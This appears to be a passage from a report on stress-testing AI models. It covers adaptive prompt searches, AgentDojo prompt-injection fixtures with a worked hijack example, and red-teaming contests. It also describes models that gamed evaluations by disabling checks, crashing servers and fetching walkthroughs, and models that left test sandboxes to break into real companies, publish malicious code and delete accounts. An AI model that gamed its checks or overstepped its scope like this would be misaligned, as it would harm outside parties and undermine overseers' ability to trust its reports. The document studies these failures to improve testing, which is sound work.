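### Looking for prompts that a model passes half the time

A replay is limited to tasks that someone has already written and run. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (Wang, Yu and Zhang, 2026) uses Thompson sampling in a search that writes new prompts as it runs. This method, Skill-Guided Boundary Search, looks for prompts that the target passes about half the time, because it is meant to measure how capable a model is.

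They use a standard model from educational testing, the Rasch model, in which a model of ability θ passes a prompt of difficulty β with probability

1 / (1 + e^−(θ − β)).

(This β is unrelated to the one in the Beta distribution.) When ability equals difficulty, the chance of passing is 50%. It drops to 27% for a prompt one unit harder and to under 2% for a prompt four units harder. Prompts with a pass chance near 50% give the tester the most information about the model's ability, while a failure on the prompt four units harder gives very little because it was nearly certain anyway.

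The search builds each prompt from a plain request and up to three "skills", which are changes that make the request harder. For a writing task, a skill might be a length limit. Thompson sampling chooses both the request and the skills. The target then answers the prompt up to 40 times, although the search gives up after 14 attempts if the results are too one-sided. If p is the share of attempts that pass, the reward is

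r = 1 − 2|p − 0.5|.

A prompt that passes 18 times out of 40 has p = 0.45 and scores 0.9. The search adds 0.9 to the α of that request's distribution and 0.1 to its β, which makes it likely to choose that request again. The search shifts towards more skills when a prompt is too easy and towards fewer when it is too hard.

A run ends after B rounds, or earlier if R rounds in a row produce no new prompt near the 50% mark. Wang and colleagues set B to 1,000 and R to 200, and also stop once they have 50 suitable prompts. With up to 40 attempts per prompt, 1,000 rounds can require as many as 40,000 answers from the target.

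The researchers tested the search on nine open-weight models in four categories, including refusing harmful requests and following detailed instructions. The search uses only results from the model it is testing, so the researchers later gave its prompts to all nine models and estimated each prompt's difficulty from their answers. Stronger models had received harder prompts, with rank correlations between 0.90 and 0.97. In 29 of the 36 combinations of model and category, the average predicted pass rate was between 40% and 60%. The average furthest from this range was 83%, for a small model on harmful requests.

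This policy is better suited to measurement than to finding dangerous failures. A prompt that breaks the target every time (p = 0) scores zero, the same as a prompt that never breaks it, so the search moves away from the most reliable failures. It does find intermittent failures, which a tester who tries each prompt once would miss about half the time.

### Dividing the budget between new topics and known failures

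When a search finds a failure, it can look for more like it or try something else. Huang and colleagues built ProbeLLM around this choice. Its Macro mode groups the questions tried so far by topic, shows a language model a typical question from each group, and asks it for a question on a different topic. Its Micro mode takes an earlier question and changes a detail, such as a name or a quantity. In both modes, the model that writes the questions can run Python code or search the web to establish the correct answer.

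ProbeLLM does not alternate between the modes on a fixed schedule. It gives each a score called an upper confidence bound and uses the higher one:

score = E/n + c √(ln N / n).

Here n is the number of probes the mode has had, E is how many of them failed, N is the total number of probes for both modes, and c sets how much to favour the less-used mode. Suppose c is 1, Macro has had 15 probes with 6 failures, and Micro has had 5 with 1. Macro scores 0.40 + 0.45 = 0.85 and Micro scores 0.20 + 0.77 = 0.97. The next probe goes to Micro despite its lower failure rate, because five probes are too few to rule it out. The search then uses the same formula to choose which earlier question to build on. Unlike Thompson sampling, which gives uncertain options a chance through random draws, this rule adds an explicit bonus to their scores.

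Huang and colleagues also define success differently from Maji and Ghose Chowdhury, using an ideal score that limits how many failures of one kind can count. With a limit of five, thirty failures of a single kind are worth 5 points, while thirty failures spread evenly across six kinds are worth 30. ProbeLLM does not calculate this score during the search, but its two modes serve the aims behind the score, which are to find many kinds of failure and collect enough examples of each.

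Huang and colleagues sort failures into kinds, which they call failure modes. A language model first describes what went wrong in each wrong answer, and a program then groups failures whose questions and descriptions are similar. For each group, a language model writes a summary from a few typical failures and a few borderline ones, each paired with a similar question that the target answered correctly. The paired questions help keep the summary from being too broad. For example, "cannot calculate interest" would be too broad if the target fails on compound interest over several years but can calculate it for a single year.

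With 100 probes for each of five benchmarks, ProbeLLM found between 10 and 19 groups of failures in each of four models. The original benchmark questions gave only 2 to 6. The method may explain some of the difference, since Macro mode searches for new topics and failures are grouped partly by topic. The same arithmetic slip in two subjects could count as two groups. Depending on the model, between 32% and 51% of failures fit no group. Human reviewers judged about 6% of the reference answers in a sample to be wrong, so a few of the recorded failures were probably correct answers.

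Other searches leave more of the decision to an attacker model. In PAIR and TAP, two methods from 2023, one model repeatedly rewrites a prompt based on the target's replies. In *AGENTICRED*, Yuan, Nöther and colleagues (2026) have a language model design the whole attack procedure, test several designs and build on the best.

Huang and colleagues compared ProbeLLM with PAIR on Llama 3.1 8B. The model answered 71% to 90% of ProbeLLM's questions incorrectly, depending on the benchmark, and 35% to 46% of PAIR's. PAIR's final success rate, which counts finished attacks rather than individual questions, was 90% to 99%, presumably because PAIR keeps rewriting a question until a version works.

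### What "none found" means

If changing the search can change the number of failures found this much, it can also determine whether a tester finds any. This is hard to show with language models because nobody can try every possible prompt to see what a search missed. *Fixed-Set Robustness in Programming by Example* (Si and Zhang, 2026) shows it on simpler systems, where it was possible to try every attack in a limited set.

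These systems, which are not language models, work like the spreadsheet feature that fills in a column after the user has typed a few entries. Given example inputs and outputs, the system looks through a set of short programs and returns the one that fits best. If "Ada Lovelace" becomes "Ada" and "Grace Hopper" becomes "Grace", it returns a program that takes the first word. An attacker who changes the output "Grace" to "Hopper" may get it to return a program that takes the second word, which will then turn "Alan Turing" into "Turing".

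In Si and Zhang's experiment, an attack may change the outputs of one or two examples. They compared three ways of searching for the most damaging changes:

- Exhaustive search tries every combination in the candidate pool.
- Greedy search finds the single change that does the most damage, keeps it, and then looks for the next.
- Beam search keeps several of the best partial attacks at each step, in this case up to 32, and extends all of them.

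They ran these on sets of 30 tasks. The sets differed in how many examples separated the correct program from a wrong rival.

| Examples that separate the programs | Changes allowed | Candidate attacks | Exhaustive | Greedy | Beam |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 15 | 30 of 30 | 30 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| 2 | 1 | 18 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 153 | 30 of 30 | 0 | 30 of 30 |
| 3 | 1 | 21 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
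| 3 | 2 | 210 | 30 of 30 | 0 | 30 of 30 |

With two changes allowed, exhaustive search broke every task and greedy search broke none. Suppose a task has seven examples, three of which distinguish the correct program from a rival. The correct program fits all seven and the rival fits four. Changing one of the three outputs to suit the rival makes the count six to five, so the system still returns the correct program. Changing a second makes it five to six, and the system returns the rival. None of the 21 possible first changes does any visible damage, so greedy search has no basis for selecting the right one.

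Beam search found all the attacks that exhaustive search found, but this was an easy test. There were only 18 or 21 possible first changes, so a beam of 32 discarded nothing before the second step. In a larger search, a beam has to drop most partial attacks, and if they all look equally harmless, it may drop the useful ones.

Random testing would have been even more misleading. Si and Zhang chose eight tasks for their fragility, and one well-chosen change broke all of them. Random typos broke a task in about 10% of attempts, and random replacements from the same candidate pool did so in 11%.

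The budget can matter as much as the method. On 66 tasks from a public collection, each with five examples, the search found no successful attack when limited to two changes, but found one for every task when allowed three. A tester who stopped at two would have reported a perfect result.

Even the result for two changes depends on the candidate pool, because the search considered only two replacement outputs for each example, out of an unlimited number of possible strings. Si and Zhang therefore describe their negative results as exact only for the pool they searched. A result of "none found" depends on the search method, the pool and the budget as well as on the target.

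A negative result can also go out of date. Si and Zhang extended their system's set of programs to handle a type of task the system had previously got wrong. The improved system solved all 79 tasks in one test set, but one of them was now open to an attack with a single change. Anyone who updates a target therefore needs to repeat the search, even if the update only adds abilities.

In a small check, Si and Zhang gave GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 20 tasks of the same kind as prompts. Altering one example reduced the models' accuracy from 100% to 0%. This shows that language models can also follow a misleading example, but the check did not compare search methods, so it does not show how often greedy search misses attacks on language models.

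Some agent failures probably need two steps. One message might lead an agent to save a misleading note, which has no visible effect until a later request leads the agent to read the note and act on it. A search that scores each message separately would find no failure after the first message and would not test what could follow from it.

Kaur's method requires trying the search on a model already known to be unsafe. That trial would reveal this blind spot only if at least one of the model's known failures took two steps.

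## Testing a tool-using agent in a simulated workplace

The airline agent in Maji and Ghose Chowdhury's logs failed through its own mistakes while serving a simulated customer who meant no harm. An office agent also has to cope with people who want it to fail. A language model receives its instructions and its data as one stream of text, so anyone who can add to what the agent reads, by emailing its user or editing a web page it visits, can try to give it orders. Researchers call this indirect prompt injection, or agent hijacking.

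Testing for prompt injection in a working mailbox would be reckless, because a successful attack might send private files to a stranger. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) provides a simulated environment where the same attack does no harm. The models first tested in it are long out of date, but researchers still use the environment.

### How the fixture works

AgentDojo simulates four settings. Each has its own tools, user tasks (ordinary requests) and injection tasks (things an attacker might want). Pairing every user task with every injection task in the same setting gives 629 test cases.

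| Setting | Tools | User tasks | Injection tasks | Test cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace (email, calendar, files) | 24 | 40 | 6 | 240 |
| Slack (team chat, web pages) | 11 | 21 | 5 | 105 |
| Travel booking | 28 | 20 | 7 | 140 |
| Banking | 11 | 16 | 9 | 144 |

The mailbox, calendar and bank account are objects in a program's memory. When the agent "sends" an email, the tool adds a record to the mailbox, and nothing leaves the machine. Debenedetti and colleagues invented all the data, some of it with language models whose output they checked by hand. The data total 136 kilobytes, far less than a real employee's mailbox.

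Some of the invented emails, files and web pages contain placeholders where an outsider could plausibly write something. The fixture fills these with the attacker's text. It has a list of the tool calls that each user task requires, which it uses to put the text in data the agent will need to read.

In a harmless invented example, a user asks the agent to find out when Thursday's team lunch is and add it to the calendar. An attacker wants the agent to send an email with the subject "Teapot" to a made-up address.

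1. The program sets up a fresh mailbox and calendar, and keeps a copy for comparison. The calendar is empty on Thursday, and the mailbox contains a message from a café confirming a table for 12:30.
2. It fills the placeholder in the café's message with a request for the "Teapot" email.
3. The agent receives the user's request and a description of the tools. It searches the mailbox, and the search tool returns the café's message with the planted text in it.
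4. The agent sends the "Teapot" email, creates the calendar entry and tells the user that lunch is at 12:30.
5. One function looks for a calendar entry at the right time and finds it, so the agent passes the user task. Another looks for a "Teapot" email to the made-up address and finds that too, so the attack counts as a success. The next case starts from fresh data.

The user in this example gets exactly what she asked for and has no reason to suspect anything, so the fixture needs separate checks for the user's task and the attacker's goal. It uses them to calculate how many user tasks the agent completes without an attack, how many it completes during one, and how often the attacker's goal is met.

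Neither check uses a language model as a judge. An injection that hijacks the agent might also hijack a judge that reads the same text, and the judge would then report no problem. Fixed checks avoid this, but they count an attack as successful only if the agent carries out every part of it correctly. If the agent obeys the attacker but mistypes the address, the attack counts as a failure. One of the travel tasks asks the agent to book the most expensive hotel in Paris and email the user's personal details to the attacker. It had a success rate of 0% against GPT-4o, although the agent often did one of the two.

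The fixture fully enforces two of the six limits on a bounded search, those on permitted actions and side effects, because the agent has only simulated tools, which change only the program's memory. It enforces part of the limit on the input space, since the attacker's text can appear only at the placeholders but can have any length or form there. The list of cases determines the budget, and one pass through all 629 cost about $35 with GPT-4o. A case ends when the agent gives its final answer. The test doesn't need a rule for stopping when an attack succeeds, because a stolen security code never leaves the simulation. The tester chooses the target, and if it is a hosted model, the provider's terms still apply.

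### What the early tests found

Debenedetti and colleagues' main attack was a message, written as if by the user, that asked the agent to do another task first. GPT-4o completed 69% of the user tasks without an attack and 50% during one, and it carried out the attacker's task in 48% of cases. Command R+, a weaker model, carried out the attacker's task in only 1% of cases, but it also completed only 25% of the user tasks. A model that can't reliably do tasks such as booking a hotel will also be unreliable when an attacker requests them, so a low attack success rate means little without the completion rate.

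The wording of the attack mattered as much as the choice of model. Three other messages with the same requests succeeded against GPT-4o 4% to 6% of the time. A message that used the wrong name for the user succeeded about half as often as one that used no name.

In January 2025 the US AI Safety Institute, a government body since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), published *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, a re-test of the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The model was then one of the most resistant in AgentDojo. Before the re-test, the institute's staff spent several days fixing bugs in the test cases. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *AgentDojo-Inspect*, the original project later adopted most of the fixes.

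They also added more dangerous injection tasks: running a program from an untrusted web address, sending all the user's cloud files to a stranger, and writing a personalised phishing email to everyone the user was due to meet. The agent needs a command line to run a program, so they gave it one inside a container, a sealed-off part of the test machine. AgentDojo's own email tool cannot reach the internet because it contains no code for doing so, but a command line can reach whatever the container's network settings allow. Preventing side effects outside the test therefore depends on those settings, which several evaluations in 2026 got wrong.

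The strongest existing attack worked on Claude 3.5 Sonnet 11% of the time. Red teamers from the American institute and its British counterpart then wrote new attacks for this model. They developed the attacks on a random part of the Workspace tasks and measured them on the rest, so the results did not come simply from fitting an attack to a few examples. The best new attack succeeded 81% of the time, so a developer who had seen only the 11% figure would have badly underestimated the model's vulnerability. The new attacks also worked in the other three settings.

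Defences that did well on fixed tests have often done much worse against attackers who adapt to them. According to *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026), these include some defences whose reported attack success rate had been zero.

CAISI then examined five injection tasks separately, ranging from sending an innocuous email to copying and deleting the user's largest files and demanding a ransom. The attacks succeeded 57% of the time on average, but that figure combines trivial outcomes with severe ones, so a user deciding whether to give an agent access to her files needs the separate figures. Getting the agent to run a malicious script was both easy and serious, since the script could enable many other attacks. Stealing files in bulk rarely worked, but it would do so much damage that even a low success rate is concerning.

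When the institute made 25 attempts at each attack, the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%. If each of the five attacks had a 57% chance of succeeding on every independent attempt, the average after 25 attempts would have been almost 100%, so some of them must have had a far lower chance. Even an attack that fails all 25 times could still succeed up to 11% of the time, according to the formula for failure-free trials.

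### How current models do

Most newer models resist the 2024 attack well. In its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Reflection AI tested 11 open-weight models on 949 AgentDojo cases each, using the same kind of message posing as the user. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Kimi K3 never carried out the attacker's task. Reflection's own model, Beam, carried it out in 3.1% of cases, GPT-OSS-120B in 32.5% and Inkling 1T in 43.4%.

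If the 949 cases were independent, zero successes would put the 95% upper bound on the success rate at about 0.3%. But the cases all share one message template, so the real upper bound is higher. Reflection AI warns that its findings of zero successes do not cover other attacks.

Nemotron 3 Ultra's 1.2% partly reflects inactivity rather than safety, because the model completed only 61% of the user tasks without an attack, and 22% in a second, harder fixture. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) describes AgentDojo's check for this, in which the tester gives the agent each injection task as an ordinary user request. If the agent can't do the task when the user asks for it, its failure to do it for an attacker isn't evidence of resistance.

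Adding a short instruction to ignore orders found in tool results reduced Inkling's rate from 43.4% to 1.1%. Reflection measured this with the same fixed message, so the result gives little idea of how well the instruction would work against an attacker who knows about it and words the message to get around it.

Figures for repeated attempts are harder to find. When VentureBeat compared the safety documents of four developers in 2026, only Anthropic reported how attack success rises with the number of attempts. OpenAI gave a single score for GPT-5.5, and Google had published no injection results for its Gemini 3 models.

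The table lists the available figures. The Opus 4.5 figures come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, the Opus 4.6 figures from VentureBeat, and the rest from Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026), which quotes Anthropic. The last column shows the rate expected if every attempt in every scenario independently had the same chance of success as the first.

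| Model and test | One attempt | Repeated attempts | With equal chances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, strong attacks | 4.7% | 33.6% after 10 | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, strong attacks | 4.7% | 63% after 100 | 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, graphical interface, no safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% after 200 | Over 99.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, injection benchmark | 0.5% | 5.5% after 15 | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5, injection benchmark | 0.2% | 2.0% after 15 | 3% |
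| Muse Spark, injection benchmark | – | 16.5% after 15 | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, injection benchmark | – | 20.0% after 15 | – |

The measured rates are all below those in the last column, and the gap is largest after 100 or 200 attempts. This is probably because the attacker succeeds early in the scenarios where the model is weak, so later attempts go to scenarios where it resists. Extrapolating from one attempt would therefore exaggerate the danger, but quoting only the rate for one attempt would leave out most of it, because an attacker who can send one email can usually send fifteen.

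Opus 5 did much better than Opus 4.5 in this table and is probably much safer, but the two models faced different attacks. Only the four models tested on the injection benchmark are directly comparable. On that benchmark, an attacker with 15 attempts was ten times as likely to succeed against GPT-5.6 Sol as against Opus 5.

The setting can affect how often attacks succeed more than the model does. In a restricted coding environment, Opus 4.6 without safeguards withstood all 200 attempts, while in a graphical interface the attackers' success rate reached 78.6%. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that Opus 5 had no failures across 129 browser scenarios in Anthropic's own software. If those scenarios were a random sample, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate would be 2.3%, but this bound would apply only to a browser agent running in that software.

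Beam's results depended heavily on the type of test. Its failure rate against the fixed message was 3.1%. Reflection also hired Gray Swan, a security company, to attack Beam with Shade, an automated attacker that makes up to 200 attempts per scenario. Individual attempts seldom worked, but at least one succeeded in most of the injection scenarios. Gray Swan had trained Shade on Claude models, so it may be less effective against other models.

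### Inviting people to attack

Automated attackers mostly vary the strategies their developers trained them on. To find new strategies, Gray Swan and the UK institute held a public competition from 8 March to 6 April 2025. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that nearly 2,000 people competed for $171,800 in prizes, making about 1.8 million attempts to attack agents built from 22 models.

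Participants reached the agents through a website. Each of the 44 scenarios had simulated tools, invented data and a stated goal, such as getting a medical assistant to disclose another patient's records. The organisers hid the models' names. An automated judge ruled on each submission, and participants could appeal to human experts from the British and American institutes.

This arrangement let the organisers draw on human ingenuity without putting live systems or real patients' records at risk. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind were among the sponsors, so they had agreed to attacks on their models that their ordinary terms of use might forbid. The participants also knew what they were taking part in. However, an attack that works on a simulated pharmacy may also work on a real one. The organisers planned to keep the ranking of models on their benchmark private, partly to prevent misuse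 of the attacks.

Participants broke every model on every type of behaviour they targeted, with more than 60,000 successful attacks in all. Instructions hidden in data worked in 27.1% of sessions, compared with 5.7% for direct requests. The organisers then selected 4,700 successful attacks and replayed them on 19 models, including two that had not been in the competition. A single query caused a violation in 20% to 60% of the scenarios, depending on the model, and most models failed in nearly all of the scenarios within 10 to 100 queries. These rates are high partly because every attack in the set had already worked on some model.

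Dziemian and colleagues report on a later round, with 464 participants, about 272,000 attempts and 13 models. This time an attack generally had to trigger the harmful action and leave no sign of it in the agent's reply. Attacks succeeded in 0.5% of about 12,000 attempts on Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model, and in 8.5% of attempts on Gemini 2.5 Pro, the least resistant. But participants found at least one working attack on Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios. Anyone using that agent for one of those 13 tasks would care more that an attack exists than how many attempts failed before it.

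The attacks that worked on Opus 4.5 also worked on the other models 44% to 81% of the time, while those that had worked on Qwen3 VL, a weaker model, never worked on Opus 4.5. A developer who tests a strong model only with attacks collected from weak ones will therefore overestimate its safety.

Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an upper bound on an agent's vulnerability within a single turn, because participants could read the whole conversation beforehand and knew exactly which action to trigger. Real attackers seldom have this information. But the rates also average over beginners and failed experiments, so a skilled attacker who reuses what has worked could succeed much more often than 0.5% of the time. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* presents such contests as a supplement to fixed tests, most useful for models that already resist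 the known attacks.

### What the fixture leaves out

A company's deployment of an agent has protections that AgentDojo lacks, and some would stop attacks that succeed in the fixture. A bank may ask the customer to confirm a payment to a new account. A mail service may block a sender after a burst of suspicious messages, long before the attacker has made 200 attempts. Many products also filter incoming text. Anthropic's safeguards reduced the attack success rate against Opus 4.6 in the graphical interface from 78.6% to 57.1%, measured after 200 attempts. The fixture also places the attack text where the agent is sure to look, whereas a real attacker's email may sit unread among thousands.

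For these reasons the fixture may overstate the failure rate, but other omissions push the measured rate down. AgentDojo resets the agent after each task. A real assistant may keep its context between tasks, so an attacker could plant instructions to wait until a user's request calls for the tool the attack needs. Debenedetti and colleagues point out that this would defeat their most effective defence, which limits the agent to the tools its current task needs and had cut the attack success rate to 7.5%.

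Account checks and rate limits can cause failures as well as prevent them. If a rate limit interrupts an agent halfway through moving files, the agent may improvise, and testers will never see how it responds if they use a fixture whose tools always work.

Real users can raise or lower the rate. One might notice a strange payment and cancel it, and another might approve whatever the agent proposes. Dziemian and colleagues required attacks to leave no trace, which gives some idea of how much a user could notice. When Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the harmful action, its reply also met the competition's criteria for leaving no trace in about 53% of cases, compared with 24% for Opus 4.5. In the remaining cases, an attentive user would have had a chance of spotting the problem, though perhaps only after the damage was done.

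The target may change after the test. Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 are successive versions of one product, and their rates after 15 attempts are 5.5% and 2.0%. In this case the newer version was safer, so the older figure would overstate the newer version's risk. Results also depend on the software around the model. Reflection ran all 11 models in its own agent software, which shortens tool results to 2,000 characters, and warns against comparing its scores with public AgentDojo results. Some models also behave differently when they take a situation to be a simulation.

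A rate measured in the fixture may therefore be higher or lower than the deployed product's rate. A tester can narrow the gap by adding the missing parts to the fixture one at a time. For example, running the same cases with and without the product's real filter shows how much the filter helps against those attacks. Simulated users are a poorer substitute because nobody knows how closely they match the people who will approve the agent's actions.

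### When a flaw in the fixture passes for a result

All these comparisons assume that the fixture measures what its designers intended. In *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, Hamin and Edelman searched CAISI's old test logs for cases where a test had failed to do this. They define evaluation cheating as a model exploiting a gap between what a task is meant to measure and how the tester implemented it, so that its solution undermines the measurement. The definition does not imply anything about the model's intentions.

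One kind of cheating is solution contamination, in which the model obtains information that gives away the answer. On Cybench, a set of capture-the-flag exercises, some models searched the internet for published walkthroughs. Another kind is grader gaming, in which the model satisfies the scoring program without doing the task. On a set of programming problems, some models disabled the checks that their code was supposed to pass.

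The clearest example comes from CAISI's internal version of CVE-Bench, in which a model has to break into a server through a particular known vulnerability. Some models instead crashed the server with a generic denial-of-service attack, and the scoring program counted this as a success even though they had not shown the skill being tested. This happened in at least 4.8% of the logs, compared with 0.1% to 0.3% for each kind of cheating found on the other two benchmarks.

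AgentDojo's checks have a similar weakness, because they mainly test what has changed and not why. Suppose the user in the lunch example had also asked the agent to email Alice, and the attacker's goal was an email to Alice. An agent that ignored the attacker completely would still fail the security check. This false result would come from a bug in the check, not from cheating by the model. The checks can be more specific than this, but the bugs that the American institute repaired show that even careful designers leave gaps.

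The most direct remedy is to read the agents' logs. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* recommends having several language models flag suspicious runs for people to check. The models do this better when they know the intended solution. CAISI now runs its coding evaluations entirely offline, and in its cybersecurity evaluations agents can only install software packages and access a list of approved domains. It has also rewritten its instructions to the agents. The old CVE-Bench prompt did not require them to use the specified vulnerability, but under the new one, crashing the server by other means counts as a failure.

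CAISI advises testers to enforce written limits like that instruction by discarding or failing any run that breaks them. This protects the score but cannot undo anything the model did during the run.

Tasks that cannot be completed within the rules need particular care. In another Gray Swan test, Beam stayed within the permitted scope of a capture-the-flag exercise in all five runs when there was a legitimate solution, but left it in four out of five runs when that was the only way to finish. Five runs are too few to estimate a precise rate, but the difference is large. A tester who accidentally makes an exercise unsolvable, for instance by misconfiguring the practice machine, may end up testing whether the model will leave the permitted scope instead of testing its skill.

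## Evaluation environments that were wrongly left connected to the internet

Irregular is a security firm that tests unreleased models for several large AI developers. Many of its tests are capture-the-flag exercises in which a model has to break into an invented company's computers. In some of the exercises it ran in 2026, everyone involved believed the tests were offline, and the instructions told the model that it had no internet access, but the connection was open. In a few runs, the model broke into the systems of a real organisation unrelated to the exercise.

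### What Anthropic found

The first public account was Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July. Anthropic had started searching its old test records a week earlier, after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had escaped from a sealed test and broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs in which its model Claude could have reached the internet. In six of them, Claude had broken into a real system. In four of the six, it had attacked the same company, so Anthropic reported three incidents affecting three organisations.

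That count was too low because the AI agent Anthropic used to find the relevant records missed some. In August, Anthropic's staff found another set of runs with internet access while collecting transcripts for METR, an independent organisation that had agreed to investigate. One of these runs, from January, was a fourth incident. Anthropic disclosed it in a longer assessment, which Reuters dates to 9 September. The total is now seven runs.

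Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, including training runs and tests unrelated to security. A first pass for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, flagged 9.2 million transcripts for Claude to review. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

| Incident | Model | What went wrong besides the open connection | Who was affected | What ended the run |
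|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name collision | Claude Opus 4.7, four runs | The invented company shared its name with a real one | The real company and its users | The company's server stopped responding (in the run that Anthropic studied most closely) |
| Software package | Claude Mythos 5, one run | Nothing stopped the model from publishing on a public service | 15 systems that installed the package, and a security company whose database the model entered | The session timed out |
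| Lost target | An internal research model, one run | The practice machine shut down after 24 hours, but the run continued | One company that the model broke into, after scanning about 9,000 possible targets | The model recognised a real company's name and stopped |
| January incident | An early version of Claude Opus 4.6, one run | The model accidentally cut off its own target, and the command for giving up did not work | One outside party, including a person whose details the model read | The token budget ran out |

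In July, Anthropic considered the name collision the most harmful incident. The model obtained passwords and a database with several hundred rows of real data. According to the September assessment, in one run the model also deleted a user's account and collected chat histories.

The package incident could have been much worse. Mythos 5 published harmful code on PyPI, the public registry from which most Python software is installed, where anyone could have downloaded it. PyPI removed the package within an hour, and Anthropic believes all 15 systems belonged to security companies that install new packages to check them.

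In all four incidents, nothing blocked the models from reaching the internet, and no written instruction prohibited them from using it. The statement "You have no internet access" was a false description of the environment rather than a prohibition. None of the four prompts stated which systems were in scope.

The runs also lacked a suitable stopping rule. Two ended at an ordinary time or token limit, one ended because the victim's server stopped responding, and one ended because the model stopped. They lasted between about 10 and 34 hours of active work. Ending each run at its first contact with an outside system would probably have prevented most of the damage.

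In three of the four incidents, the model went outside the test environment after failing to solve the exercise or losing its target. Beam behaved similarly in Gray Swan's unsolvable exercise. In the January incident, the model tried to give up as soon as it recognised that the task was impossible, and tried seven more times later in the run. A working way to quit might have ended that run before the model reached anyone outside.

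### Which disclosures share a cause

On 4 August, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its models had also reached the internet from Irregular's exercises. The invented target in one test shared its name with a real domain, and a model broke into the real website through a basic weakness.

Meta and Google have reported related incidents. Parnes (2026) says in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* that Google took about four months to confirm a breach that happened in May. Irregular does not name its customers in *Addressing Recent Incidents*, but it attributes all the disclosures that followed Anthropic's to the same underlying issue in its environment.

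Two other incidents from the same summer had different causes. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI's models broke out of an environment that really was sealed. In a test by UK AISI, which OpenAI disclosed in the same post, the testers had deliberately turned on internet access.

Because the Irregular cases share a cause, adding up each developer's incidents would overstate the number of victims. Irregular says that different models targeted the domain with the colliding name. During its attack, Opus 4.7 found user accounts with addresses such as "ctf@example.com", which Anthropic suspects other AI models had left there. Models from several developers may therefore have entered one small company's systems within a few months.

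### Why 6 in 141,006 is not a failure rate

The denominator of a failure rate should include only the runs in which the failure could have happened. For these incidents, those are the runs in which the connection was open and the model had some reason to look beyond the exercise. A model that finds the flag in twenty minutes has no such reason. Six break-ins in all 141,006 runs is a rate of about one in 23,500, but if only 60 of the runs had met both conditions, the rate would be one in ten.

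The ratio means little because it depends on which transcripts are counted. In the wider search it was seven runs in 481 million, or about one in 69 million, which is nearly 3,000 times lower than the first figure. It fell because Anthropic had added hundreds of millions of transcripts to the denominator, many of them from tasks unrelated to breaking into computers, and not because the models had become any safer between July and September.

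The numerator is also flawed because it includes only the break-ins that Anthropic detected, and the first search missed one. That run was not among the 141,006, so adding it to get seven in 141,006 would also be wrong.

The runs were also not independent. Four of the original six came from one exercise, in which the target happened to share its name with a real company. If Irregular had run that exercise ten times as often, the count would probably have been much higher with the same models. Formulas that assume independent probes therefore cannot put a meaningful bound on the rate.

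The search establishes that at least seven runs led to a break-in, and that the victims Anthropic could reach before its July report had not noticed. To find out how likely a model is to attack a real system when it can, testers would have to put it in that position many times under controlled conditions.

### Why a short trial would have missed the problem

Irregular says that such incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually late in the run and often after hundreds of turns. As a measure of risk, this ratio has the same weaknesses as the earlier one, but it helps explain why nobody noticed the incidents.

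Suppose a tester rehearses an exercise before using it, and one run in 10,000 leads to an attack on an outside system. With 100 rehearsals, the chance of seeing at least one attack is 1 − 0.9999^100, or about 1%. With 1,000 rehearsals it is about 10%, and reaching 95% requires about 30,000. Irregular usually has 48 to 72 hours to complete an evaluation of thousands of runs. Attacks were presumably more likely in the exercise with the colliding name, so rehearsing that one would have been more likely to reveal an attack, but the tester would have needed to know which exercise to rehearse.

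Short rehearsals are even less useful than these figures suggest, because the incidents happened late in the runs. In the run that Anthropic studied most closely, Opus 4.7 spent about 1,800 actions on its intended target before it found the real company. A rehearsal that stopped after 500 actions would not have reached that point, no matter how often the tester repeated it. In the lost-target incident, the practice machine shut down after 24 hours, so a shorter rehearsal could not have shown what the model would do next.

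Testing the connection itself is much easier than watching for a model to use it. An open connection is there in every run, even if a model uses it only once in 10,000. A short program that tries to reach an outside address can find the fault on its first attempt, before any model starts work.

### What the models had been told

Anthropic and Irregular describe the instructions differently. Anthropic says its prompts set no limit on where Claude could look for the flag. Irregular says the instructions in the name-collision exercise gave the target's name and internal addresses. It says a handful of runs went to the real domain "despite receiving no such instructions".

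Both accounts can be true, because an address gives the model a starting point but does not exclude other targets. Opus 4.7 began with the intended target, then looked for anything else that belonged to the invented company. The prompt contained no written scope that prohibited this.

The companies also differ on how far the problem extended. Irregular says it originated in a single evaluation scenario, whereas Anthropic says each of its incidents involved a different scenario. Irregular's description fits the name collision, the incident its post concentrates on, but not the package, the lost target or the January incident, where the common factor was the open connection.

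Anthropic attributes that connection to a misunderstanding with Irregular. Irregular says it provided internet access unintentionally, but argues that some tests need controlled access because real attackers use the internet. Irregular now plans to agree with its customers in writing on each exercise's setup and assumptions. A one-page record of whether the network was open could have exposed the mismatch if someone had checked it against the machines.

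The companies now also disagree about the models' behaviour. Irregular says the name-collision incident shows nothing notable about how any model behaves, because the website was poorly protected and most leading models could have broken into it. Anthropic at first took a similar view and called the incidents closer to an operational failure. In September it concluded that the models had also reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly.

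### Invented companies and real domains

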